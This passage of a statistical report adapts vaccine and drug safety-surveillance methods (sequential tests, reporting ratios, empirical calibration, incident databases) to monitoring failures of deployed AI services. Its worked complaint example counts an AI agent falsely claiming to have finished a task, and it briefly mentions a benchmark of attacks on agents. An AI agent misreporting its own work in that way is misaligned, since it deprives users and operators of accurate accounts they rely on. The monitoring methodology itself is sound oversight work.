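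Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues tried three versions of this scan on data from two late-stage vaccine trials and on simulated data (*Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, 2024). One compared periods within the same person, another compared groups of participants, and the third was based on the log-rank test, which compares how soon events occur in different groups. They checked the results from the trial data against side effects already listed in the product's safety information.

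An operator could similarly scan failures in the days after a model update, after first testing the scan on known faults. But the tree has to suit the problem. If a fault causes wrong doses in medical answers and wrong units in cooking recipes, the two increases lie on distant branches and the scan will not combine them. Very rare failures also leave most categories empty. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* lists a modified version for counts with too many zeros for the Poisson model.

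### Lethal advice and spelling mistakes

A false discovery rate gives every alarm equal weight. Suppose an operator raises 90 correct alarms about spelling mistakes and 10 false ones about lethal advice. The share of false alarms is 10%, as intended, but every alarm about lethal advice is false. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the many correct spelling alarms would also have made the threshold for lethal advice less strict, even though they provide no evidence about it.

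Robertson and colleagues describe *penalty weights*, which make some alarms count more than others. If an alarm about lethal advice counts ten times as much, the weighted share of false alarms in the example is 100/190, or 53%, which makes the problem visible. But penalty weights mainly protect against false alarms in important categories, and for lethal advice the operator may worry more about missing a real increase. *Prior weights* loosen the limits for chosen tests and tighten the others to compensate. They were designed to favour tests that are more likely to find something, but an operator can also use them to favour severe failures.

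Separate false-alarm budgets are easier to explain. Suppose an operator tests all 2,000 streams after an update, with a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Lethal advice, one of the 50 categories, accounts for 40 of the streams. If the 5% is split equally, every stream needs a likelihood ratio of 40,000 to raise an alarm. If lethal advice gets half the budget, its streams need a ratio of only 1,600 and the others need 78,400. For a rise from 1 to 3 failures a day, this shortens the average delay for lethal advice from about 8.2 days to 5.7 and lengthens it for everything else from 8.2 to 8.7. Lethal advice gains much more than the other categories lose because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold and only 40 streams share its half of the budget.

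The operator has to set the weights or budgets before looking at the results. Moving a category to the larger budget because its count looks high raises the chance of a false alarm by an unknown amount.

### Categories invented after seeing the data

Reviewers often notice a pattern that nobody had listed in advance. Suppose they read a day's 100 failures and find three involving medicine for pet tortoises. If there are 1,000 equally common topics, each averages 0.1 failures a day, and the chance of three or more in a topic named beforehand is about 1 in 6,500. But the reviewers would have noticed three failures in any topic, and at least one topic reaches three by chance about one day in seven. Correcting for 2,000 existing streams does not help, because the new category was not among them, and nobody can count all the patterns the reviewers might have noticed.

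The operator can still use the new category by testing it on conversations that no one consulted when defining it, whether older or later ones. An online procedure can add such a test at any time, provided that the limit is set before the result is known. The wait for later conversations is short if the problem is serious. If the tortoise failures really occur three times a day, there is an 80% chance of at least two more the next day, compared with 0.5% if the cluster was a coincidence.

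## Continuous testing in vaccine safety surveillance

Clinical trials include too few people to reveal a very rare side effect, so it may appear only after doctors start giving the vaccine to the public. Researchers who monitor new vaccines in the United States choose a short list of outcomes before they start counting, so they don't test patterns they have only just noticed. They then test the growing counts every week.

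### Rapid cycle analysis

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health-care organisations, in 1990. The network has 13 members, 11 of which supply electronic health records, according to the *Vaccine Safety Datalink* page of HCSRN, an association of health-system research centres. The records link each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses in clinics, emergency departments and hospitals. Researchers therefore know how many people received a vaccine and can calculate rates of later diagnoses, which they cannot do from voluntary reports alone.

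In 2005, the network adopted near-real-time monitoring, called *rapid cycle analysis* (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). An early use was monitoring a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, which Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) describe in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*. Every week, eight health plans updated their counts of vaccinations and diagnoses by age, sex and site. They shared only these counts and kept patients' records at the plans.

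The researchers counted a diagnosis if it came within 42 days of vaccination, a period called the *risk window*. They looked for outcomes that were serious, clearly defined, plausibly caused by the vaccine, and already present in voluntary reports. Dizziness, for example, was too vague, and pilot work had suggested that vague outcomes would produce false *safety signals*. A safety signal is a statistical excess that warrants investigation but does not yet show harm.

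One way to judge the counts is to compare them with historical rates. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary, the researchers used a background rate of 1.4 cases per 100,000 people a year. They scaled this rate to 42 days and multiplied it by the number of doses. After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, they expected 0.18 cases and had found none.

Davis credits the early results with reassuring federal agencies when voluntary reports of the syndrome were causing concern. But these results were weak evidence, because even if the vaccine had raised the risk tenfold, the network would have had a 17% chance of finding no cases in those 106 weeks. Davis acknowledges that a definitive answer required a much larger study.

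The researchers also used a concurrent comparison group of adolescents who had a preventive check-up without receiving the vaccine. Strict matching by age, sex, week and health plan would have left about half of the vaccinated group unmatched, so the researchers loosened the criteria. A concurrent group protects against changes over time in diseases or in how doctors record them. Historical rates can produce a signal sooner when an outcome is very rare, because even two cases are suspicious when almost none are expected.

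### Kulldorff's maximized test

The Datalink's researchers first tried Wald's test, which compares the baseline with a single increased rate chosen in advance. They found that two choices of that rate could give opposite conclusions about the same vaccine. Suppose they expect 100 cases and observe 120. That count is 6.5 times as likely under a 20% increase as under no increase, but 20 million times as likely under no increase as under a doubling.

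Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this with the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*. It compares the baseline with whichever increased rate fits the data best. For c observed and m expected events, that is c/m times the baseline. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

LLR = m − c + c · ln(c/m)

if c is greater than m, and zero otherwise. The tree-based scan statistic uses the same formula for each branch. With 10 events observed and 4 expected, LLR is 4 − 10 + 10 · ln(2.5) = 3.16. The count is about 24 times as probable at 2.5 times the baseline as at the baseline itself.

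The concurrent version tests whether cases are equally likely to come from either group. In the meningococcal study, the threshold for a signal of facial paralysis was a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of 2.89. Three early cases in the vaccinated group and none in the comparison group gave an LLR of 2.08. The next case was in the comparison group, which reduced the LLR to 0.52. By week 44, each group had four cases and the LLR was zero.

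Picking the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes chance excesses look stronger than they are, so the test lacks the guarantee of a bet fixed in advance. Even with a correct baseline, LLR would eventually exceed any fixed threshold if monitoring never ended. Researchers therefore have to choose a maximum length of surveillance beforehand, measured by the number of events they expect if the vaccine has no effect. They then calculate a *critical value*, the threshold that LLR has a 5% chance of reaching before surveillance ends if nothing is wrong.

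Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values for different plans. Some plans require a minimum number of observed events before a signal is possible:

| Expected events by the end of surveillance | No minimum | At least 4 events | At least 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.30 | 2.62 | not possible |
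| 10 | 3.47 | 2.92 | 2.28 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 3.18 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 3.64 | 3.36 |

Ten events when 4 were expected would give a test statistic of 3.16. This would be a signal in a plan with 10 expected events and a minimum of four, where the critical value is 2.92. It would not be a signal without the minimum, and it would narrowly miss in a plan with 20 expected events and the same minimum. Longer surveillance needs a higher critical value because there are more opportunities for a false alarm, but the increase is slow. With no minimum, planning for 1,000 expected events instead of 10 raises the critical value only from 3.47 to 4.32.

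Requiring a minimum number of events before a signal helps because signals from very early events use up much of the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm. In the plan with 10 expected events and no minimum, a single event triggers a signal if it occurs before the expected count reaches about 0.012. This has a 1.2% chance of happening when nothing is wrong, which is almost a quarter of the permitted 5%. Ruling out such early signals allows a lower threshold later.

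Kulldorff and Silva calculated the effect of requiring a minimum number of events before a signal, for a vaccine that doubles the risk and surveillance planned for 20 expected events. Raising the minimum from one event to six increased power from 92% to 95% and shortened the average time to a signal from 6.96 expected events to 6.57. A minimum of 10 gave slightly more power, but the average time to a signal was as long as with no minimum. They suggest a minimum of three to six events, though monitoring still has to start with the first dose because those events could all come early.

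### One seizure signal and nine false ones

In 2005 US regulators licensed a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Researchers already knew that the older vaccine against the first three could cause seizures brought on by fever. Rapid cycle analysis showed a further increase in these seizures with the combined vaccine, concentrated 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Children who received it had about twice the risk of those who received the older vaccine and a separate varicella vaccine (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73 times).

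*Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* puts the excess at 4.3 seizures per 10,000 doses, or one for every 2,300 children vaccinated. In 2008 the US advisory committee on vaccination dropped its preference for the combined vaccine, according to *Varicella vaccination in Europe*. The CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children unless a parent preferred the combination. An expert panel cited in *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases* still favoured the combined vaccine, judging that the benefits greatly outweighed the risk.

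*Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* pooled clinical trials and found no significant difference in vaccine-related seizures over a 43-day risk window. The trials were small for such a rare outcome, and the long window also diluted the effect. If a risk doubles for four days and is normal for the other 39, the total risk rises by only 9%.

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of monitoring in a population of 9.2 million. The network monitored five to seven outcomes for each of five vaccines and found ten signals. The seizure signal led to a change in national policy, and the other nine turned out to be false.

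Chance explains few of the nine false signals. Monitoring five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each makes 25 to 35 tests. If each test had a 5% chance of a false signal, as in the meningococcal study, the network should have had one or two by chance. It should have had up to about four if it had tested every outcome against both kinds of comparison. Yih and colleagues list other causes, including imprecise background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, errors in recorded diagnoses, and changes over time in diseases or in how doctors coded them.

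The test controls false signals that come from chance, but a small error in the assumed background rate can still make a safe vaccine look harmful. If the true rate is 30% higher than assumed, there will typically be 130 cases by the time 100 are expected. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is then 4.1, which exceeds the critical value of 3.95 for surveillance planned to end at that point.

A trend in record-keeping can also reverse a result. While developing the system, the Datalink's researchers compared two whooping cough vaccines and found that the newer one appeared to cause more seizures, although trials had shown the opposite. Health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years in which doctors switched to the newer vaccine. Once the researchers corrected for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

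Nine false signals in three years is manageable, and Davis reports that investigators dismissed most of them fairly quickly. However, the system isn't necessarily faster than voluntary reporting. When Lieu and colleagues replayed the records of a 1998 rotavirus vaccine that caused bowel obstruction, the test signaled in the 16th week, about when doctors' reports were drawing attention to the problem.

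### Clotting after the Janssen vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing use of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors had reported six cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low platelet counts, after about 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

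Six cases were enough because the combination is so unusual. Platelets help blood to clot, so patients with clots don't normally have low platelets. Suppose that clots in these veins affect 10 people per million a year. About 2.6 cases would occur by chance in the two weeks after 6.8 million doses, and six cases would give an LLR of only 1.6. If one in ten of these patients normally had low platelets as well, the expected number with both would be 0.26, and six cases would give an LLR of 13. These background figures are illustrative, but the two LLRs would still differ widely if the figures were far off.

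European doctors had already described the same combination after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which uses similar technology, so no one had invented the category after seeing these six patients.

Rapid cycle analysis was very unlikely to find this problem. Lieu and colleagues estimated that it could detect events affecting between about one person in 1,000 and one in 50,000, but the six cases amounted to fewer than one per million doses. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April with a warning about the risk, after the known cases had risen to 15. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, or about three per million doses, and nine of these were fatal. Even at that rate, the expected number of cases in a network that had given 200,000 doses would have been only 0.6.

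### The stroke signal of January 2023

The second COVID-19 vaccine example began in the Datalink itself. In late 2022, rapid cycle analysis produced a signal for ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked artery, among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's bivalent booster. The booster targeted both the original virus and the Omicron variant. The CDC and the FDA announced the signal in January 2023 and kept recommending the booster while they investigated.

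The test compared strokes in the first 21 days after vaccination with those in days 22 to 42. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and that vaccinated people seemed to have unusually few strokes in the later period. Such a dip can create a signal on its own or exaggerate one. If 100 strokes were normal in each period and chance produced 115 in the first and 85 in the second, the risk would appear 35% higher in the first period.

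Other data sources did not support the signal. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration in patients aged 65 years* cites reports of no increased risk in the FDA's and the European Medicines Agency's databases, and similar conclusions from French health records.

*Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) later analysed 4,933 strokes at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. It compared the stroke rate soon after vaccination with the rate at other times in the same people, and included patients who had not received the booster to correct for seasonal changes. Among all recipients of the Pfizer booster, the rate in the first 21 days was 0.90 times the rate at other times (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.12). Over 42 days, the ratio for people aged 65 and over was 0.96 (0.79 to 1.17).

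These results are strong evidence against a large increase. They are not fully independent of the original signal, because Kaiser Permanente Southern California belongs to the Datalink. However, Xu and colleagues also cite studies in England and Israel that found no increase.

The evidence is less settled for people who received an influenza vaccine on the same day. The original signal was strongest in those who received a high-dose or adjuvanted (immune-boosting) influenza vaccine. A study of Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, found no significant overall increase, but it found an association in this group in days 22 to 42 after the Pfizer booster. Xu and colleagues found nothing similar in people over 65, but in younger people who had received both vaccines they found 2.13 times the usual rate over 42 days, with an interval from 1.01 to 4.46.

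Xu and colleagues did not adjust for the number of subgroups they tested, to avoid missing a possible risk. Three of the 53 estimates in their main 42-day results have intervals entirely above 1. Chance alone would produce about one, but this is only a rough guide because the groups overlap. Researchers who read the patients' charts confirmed 24 of the 37 strokes in the younger group. The estimate rose slightly to 2.34, but with fewer cases the interval widened to 0.97–5.65.

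### Checking a safety signal

A practical order is to start with the cheapest checks:

1. **Data errors.** Investigators look for duplicated records, missing weeks and vaccinations with the wrong date. Separate results for each site can show whether one health plan accounts for the whole excess.
2. **Coding.** A new diagnosis code or better record-keeping can raise the count without any more people falling ill.
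3. **The comparison group.** Investigators repeat the analysis with another group and correct for differences such as age and season. They also check whether cases cluster at a plausible time after vaccination, as the seizures did.
4. **Another source of data.** A real effect should normally appear in other health systems too, provided that they are large enough to detect it.
5. **Chart review.** Doctors read the full medical records to confirm each diagnosis and find out when the illness began.

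The third step can include a *negative control*, an outcome that the vaccine could not plausibly affect. If this outcome also increases, the comparison is probably faulty.

Investigators shouldn't always leave chart review until last. Reading six charts takes little time, and for the Janssen cases the details in the charts were the main evidence. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviewed 18 studies that used rapid cycle analysis and found that two-thirds reported only signal detection, with no follow-up evaluation.

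### What carries over to AI traffic

The operator of an AI service can track exposure even more completely than the Datalink does, because it can log which version of the system handled every conversation. Health plans may miss a vaccination given elsewhere. The operator can also assign users to versions at random, which makes a better comparison group than matching does.

Choosing outcomes in advance works equally well. Before releasing a new version, an operator could define five kinds of failure, estimate a baseline for each and decide how long to monitor them. If one kind normally occurs 4 times a day, monitoring until 10 failures are expected would take two and a half days. If an alarm requires at least four failures, 10 on the first day would raise one. Together, five such tests have up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so the operator may want a stricter limit on each. A cumulative-sum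 chart or an e-detector is more suitable for monitoring with no planned end.

Risk windows are useful for faults that appear only under certain conditions. The memory bug in Claude Code, for example, affected sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Counting failures only in resumed sessions would have kept the many unaffected ones from diluting the effect. Negative controls are also easy to find, such as a product that did not receive the update. If failures rise just as much in that product, the detector or the reviewers may have changed.

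Continuous testing assumes that the product stays the same, which is often untrue of AI systems. A vaccine usually keeps the same formula for at least a season, but an operator may change the model, its instructions or its tools several times a month. These changes matter less for the hypothetical service, which has 100 failures a day. An application with 100,000 conversations a day and one failure per million would take 100 days to accumulate an average of 10 failures, and by then the count might include failures from several versions.

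Old data may change as well. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out that sequential tests usually assume that the data used in earlier tests stay the same. This assumption fails for health records when insurance claims arrive late or someone corrects a diagnosis. It also fails in AI monitoring when operators run a new detector over old conversations or reviewers revise their labels. Operators should keep the labels used in each test and treat a relabelled history as a new analysis.

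The greatest difference is who records the outcome. The doctor who diagnoses a seizure does not usually work for the vaccine's manufacturer, and the patient goes to hospital whether or not anyone is monitoring the vaccine. An AI operator usually relies on its own detector and reviewers to decide what counts as a failure. It may never learn about harm after the conversation, such as an illness caused by a wrong dose. Davis considers it essential that investigators can examine signals and publish their findings without outside pressure, which is harder to guarantee when they work for the company whose product they check. An operator could reduce this problem by having outside reviewers label a random sample of the same conversations.

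## Finding signals in voluntary reports: methods from drug safety

Rapid cycle analysis covers only a short list of outcomes, and an AI operator's detectors check only for failures that are already defined. Voluntary reports can reveal other problems, because doctors and patients tell regulators about suspected side effects of every kind, and users complain to AI companies about whatever went wrong.

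Voluntary reports alone aren't enough to calculate a failure rate because they don't include the number of people exposed. Eight complaints about a new version of an AI system might come from a million conversations or a hundred million, and other users may have had the same problem without complaining.

*Disproportionality analysis* avoids this problem by comparing reports with other reports. If a drug damages the liver, liver damage should make up a larger share of the reports about that drug than of the reports about other drugs.

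### The two-by-two table

Suppose an operator has 200 complaints about a new version and 10,000 about other versions. Some of them concern an agent that claimed to have finished a task when it had not:

| | False claims of finished work | All other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 8 | b = 192 | 200 |
| Other versions | c = 40 | d = 9,960 | 10,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the failure's share of complaints about the new version by its share of complaints about the others:

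PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 4% / 0.4% = 10

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = ad/bc = 10.4

The two are close because the failure is a small part of all complaints. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of muscle breakdown caused by drugs, gives the 95% confidence interval as

exp(ln(ROR) ± 1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

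which here runs from 4.8 to 22.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from 1/a, because a is the smallest number in the table.

A ratio of 10 does not mean that the new version fails ten times as often. In a white paper on its data mining, the FDA warns that such an association is statistical and does not establish cause or risk with certainty. The ratio can rise because a product has improved. Suppose a version would normally receive 1,000 complaints, of which four, the usual 0.4%, are about false claims. If its developers fix a bug behind 800 of the other complaints, the same four make up 2% of the remaining 200, and the PRR rises from 1 to 5.

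### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

The Bayesian measures start from an expected count. Of all 10,200 complaints, 48 concern false claims, so if version and failure are unrelated, the 200 complaints about the new version should include 0.94 complaints about false claims. They include 8, which is 8.5 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the expected count is calculated from all complaints, including those about the new version.

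Like the ratios for small user groups, this ratio is unreliable when the expected count is tiny. In an example from *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025), a single report where 0.001 were expected gives a ratio of 1,000. The same shrinkage formula, (x + a)/(E + a), helps here, where x is the number of reports observed, E is the number expected, and a now sets the strength of the shrinkage. In *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) use an example with one report and an expected count of 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, and shrinkage with a = 0.5 reduces it to 2.94.

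The same formula separates two versions that both have a PRR of 10:

| Complaints about false claims | Observed ÷ expected | After shrinkage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 200 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 2.6 to 10.5 |
| 1 of 25 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 7.8 |

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports, uses the *information component*. This is the base-2 logarithm of the shrunk observed-to-expected ratio, so 0 means no association and each additional 1 means a doubling of that ratio. Analysts look at IC025, the lower end of its 95% interval. With the formula above, IC025 is 1.4 for the eight complaints and −2.5 for the single one. UMC's *vigiMethods* describes a ranking that combines IC025 with how recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, how complete they are and whether they include a written account.

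The FDA's measure is the *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM). Its prior distribution, fitted to the whole database, has two parts, one for the many drug–event pairs with ratios near 1 and one for the few with higher ratios. In the FDA's data, a ratio of 10,000 based on a single report shrinks almost to 1. The agency monitors EB05, the lower end of the 90% interval. According to an FDA document, an EB05 above 2 means 95% confidence that the true ratio is more than double the expected one.

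### A common screening rule and its yield

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed three minimum criteria for a safety signal: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4, and at least three reports. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The eight complaints have a chi-squared of 54 and easily pass. The single complaint has a chi-squared of 7.9 without a correction for small counts, so only the three-report minimum rules it out.

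A pair of version and failure can satisfy the rule by chance. If the two are unrelated and the expected count is 1, three or more complaints occur about 8% of the time, so 2,000 such pairs would give about 160 false signals. Some researchers therefore also limit the false discovery rate, as *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* does for a group of antibiotics.

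Evans and colleagues tested the rule on the 15 newly marketed British drugs with the most reports. It produced 481 signals over 1996–98. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease under treatment, and 17% (about 82 signals) needed further evaluation. The high share of known side effects is good evidence that the rule finds real effects, at least when reports are plentiful.

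A harder test is whether screening finds side effects before anyone else does. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested this in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) by replaying several years of reports it had received, using a slightly different rule: three or more reports and a PRR whose 95% interval lay above 1. Regulators had added 405 important side effects to product information during that time. Screening would have found 217 of them earlier, by 2.45 years on average, and 79 later, and it would have missed 109. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each one found early, which seems a modest amount of work for two years' warning. But because screening missed more than a quarter of the side effects, EMA recommended it as an addition to its other methods.

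EMA's database received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, and the agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from member states. By the end of the year, 26 of these had led to a recommendation to change the product information, and 21 were still under assessment.

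The threshold matters more than the choice between PRR, ROR and the Bayesian measures. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites comparisons in which the measures performed about equally well when each had a suitable threshold. To reduce false signals, it recommends requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a high ratio threshold can exclude real but moderate risks.

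### Under-reporting, publicity, duplicates and masking

Under-reporting does not always distort these ratios. If users report only one failure in 100, regardless of the version or type of failure, the counts shrink but the PRR stays the same on average. It also stays the same if users of the new version complain twice as often about everything, or if users of all versions report false claims more readily than spelling mistakes.

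The table can mislead when users of one version become especially likely to report one failure. A news story might make users of a new version ten times as likely to report its false claims. Even if that version is no worse than the others, the table will look nearly the same as if its false claims had really increased tenfold. The EMA guideline lists publicity about unfounded concerns among the reasons reports can rise without a new safety problem. Investigators can check whether the excess existed before the story appeared.

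Duplicates inflate counts too. If the eight complaints came from two people, the operator would have only two cases, too few for the screening rule. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one case can enter a database several times, for example when a doctor and a patient both report it or several organisations report the same journal article. The paper's program compares pairs of reports and gives more weight to rare matches, so two reports that name the same obscure drug score higher than two that name paracetamol. It also extracts dates from the written accounts.

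For vaccines, 92% of the pairs the duplicate detector marked were real duplicates, and it found 80% to 85% of the known duplicates. For medicines, only 54% of the marked pairs were real duplicates, and it found 40% to 86% of the known ones, depending on the test set. Deleting every marked report would therefore remove many genuine cases. Vaccination campaigns are especially difficult because many similar people receive the same product on the same day. An outage in an AI service would create the same problem because hundreds of users would independently send almost identical complaints.

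*Masking* occurs when another problem hides a signal. Suppose that other versions have drawn 10,000 complaints, and that 1,000 of these concern one broken version. If 364 of those 1,000 are about false claims, along with 36 of the remaining 9,000, false claims make up 4% of the comparison group. The new version's PRR falls from 10 to 1, although the new version has not changed. Leaving the broken version out of the comparison restores the PRR to 10.

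An unrelated problem in the new version can also mask the signal. If its users send 1,400 extra complaints about an irritating tone, the eight complaints are only 0.5% of 1,600, and the PRR is 1.25. An operator can reduce this masking by calculating ratios separately for each language or product. The EMA guideline reports that analyzing subgroups separately improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases, and that age and region were the most promising ways to divide the reports. Small databases may not have enough reports to divide.

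### Calibrating p-values with negative controls

An ordinary p-value accounts for chance but not for these biases. Researchers can measure the biases by running the same analysis on many *negative controls*, pairs of products and outcomes that they believe to be unrelated. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of ingrown toenails in a comparison of two blood thinners, neither of which should cause them. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of whether certain antibiotics damage the body's main artery, used 38 other drugs as negative controls, including vitamin C and an allergy medicine.

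If the analysis were unbiased, about 5% of the negative controls would have p-values below 0.05. If many more do, *empirical calibration* replaces the usual assumption of no bias with the distribution of results from the controls. Let θ be the logarithm of the ratio under test and s its standard error. Let m be the average bias on the logarithmic scale and v its standard deviation, both estimated from the controls after allowing for chance. The calibrated test statistic is

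z = (θ − m) / √(v² + s²)

Suppose unrelated version–failure pairs have a typical ratio of 1.5 instead of 1, and v is 0.5. With a standard error of 0.38, as in the complaint example, about a third of unrelated pairs would appear significant at the 5% level. A PRR of 3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.004 but a calibrated p-value of 0.27. The PRR of 10 remains significant, with a calibrated p-value of 0.003.

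More data reduces s but not v. With these biases, a ratio below 4 would never be significant, however many complaints the operator collected.

Schuemie and colleagues proposed the method in 2014 after applying three common study designs to negative controls and finding far too many significant results. They estimated that at least 54% of published drug-safety findings with p-values below 0.05 would no longer be significant after calibration. This estimate holds only if the biases in published studies resemble those in their tests. Some studies have much less bias. In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, 91% to 96% of the confidence intervals for negative controls included the value for no effect, close to the ideal 95%, and calibration changed the p-values very little.

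Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected in 2016 that the method assumes normally distributed biases, which is hard to verify, and that calibration can hide real effects. If the PRR of 3 in the example came from a real fault, the operator would miss it. The controls must also have the same biases as the pair under test. For example, a news story about liver damage will not affect reports of ingrown toenails, so those reports can't be used to measure the bias the story causes.

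Choosing the controls can also introduce an error. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes a selection process that checks databases of voluntary reports for disproportionate reporting. This is sensible for a study of medical records, but anyone who used those controls to calibrate ratios from the same report database would underestimate the bias, because the selection process would already have removed the pairs with the most misleading ratios.

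### Complaints about AI systems

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individual reports about AI systems and cites the US vaccine-reporting system as a precedent. To tabulate failures by version from such reports, an operator needs to know which version each complaint concerns. Users rarely know this, so the complaint form should attach the conversation's identifier, which the operator can use to look up the version, server and settings.

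The table also needs a fixed list of failure categories and a rule for complaints that mention several. Whoever assigns the categories shouldn't see which version a complaint is about, since a person who expects a new version to make false claims may classify vague complaints as false claims. Complaints about a new version should be compared with complaints made about other versions in the same weeks, or in the same period after their own release, because new products attract attention.

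Some cells of the table must be zero. Tan and colleagues give the example of an injection-site reaction to a drug that patients swallow. The AI equivalent is a complaint about distorted images from a version that produces only text. Such impossible pairs make poor negative controls, because nobody will report them even when publicity is intense. Better controls come from past releases that changed only the payment page or the colour of a menu. Any increase in reports of false claims or bad medical advice after those releases must come from chance, publicity or some other change in reporting. An operator would need dozens of these pairs of release and complaint to estimate the spread of the biases.

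Unlike a drug regulator, the operator also knows its traffic, so it can calculate complaints about a failure per million conversations. A general increase in complaints raises this rate but not the PRR. Fixing an unrelated bug removes other complaints, which raises the PRR but not the rate. If both rise, neither cause alone is enough to explain it, but publicity about that particular failure could be. Reviewers then need to read the conversations and audit a random sample chosen without regard to complaints.

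### Public databases of AI incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases available to outsiders, such as the AI Incident Database, contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers can collect far more about their own systems. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that incident counts from these databases cannot be used to measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. They demonstrate their approach on self-driving vehicles, where companies must report incidents and the number of incidents can be divided by the distance travelled.

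*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. Small differences at each filter multiply. If one type of harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance, 26% of the first type and 1.6% of the second reach the database. The first type would appear 17 times as common as the second even if both happened equally often.

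Studies of incident collections in 2026 describe this kind of distortion:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone reports.
- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), on 1,901 incidents, found more linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. It also warns that media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking companies, so the ranking is not evidence that OpenAI's systems are unusually dangerous.
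- *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives one record to each event or coordinated disclosure, however many victims it had. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies that disclose more appear more often.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reported incidents, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It says under-reporting is probably the larger effect now, but the incident counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

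Researchers can calculate how strong a bias would have to be to explain a pattern. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests the *E-value*, which for a risk ratio RR is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)). If harm appears twice as common in highly automated systems, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both automation and harm by a ratio of at least 3.4 to account for the whole difference. The E-value applies to confounding, not to selective reporting, which could produce the same difference if harms from highly automated systems were twice as likely to be reported.

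According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), analysis across many incidents requires shared categories and a shared reporting system, and such work is still at an early stage. Incident collections are already useful for finding gaps in tests, which doesn't require knowing how often incidents occur. The Agent Incident Registry sorts incidents into twelve categories, each a part of an agent's environment where things can go wrong. Its researchers sorted the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, the same way and found that they fell into only three of the categories.

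## What can be concluded when a failure has never been observed

Charts, corrections and reporting ratios all depend on counting observed failures. For the worst kinds of failure, such as an agent helping someone build a working weapon, operators hope to observe none, and they need to know how much they can conclude from a count of zero.

### The rule of three

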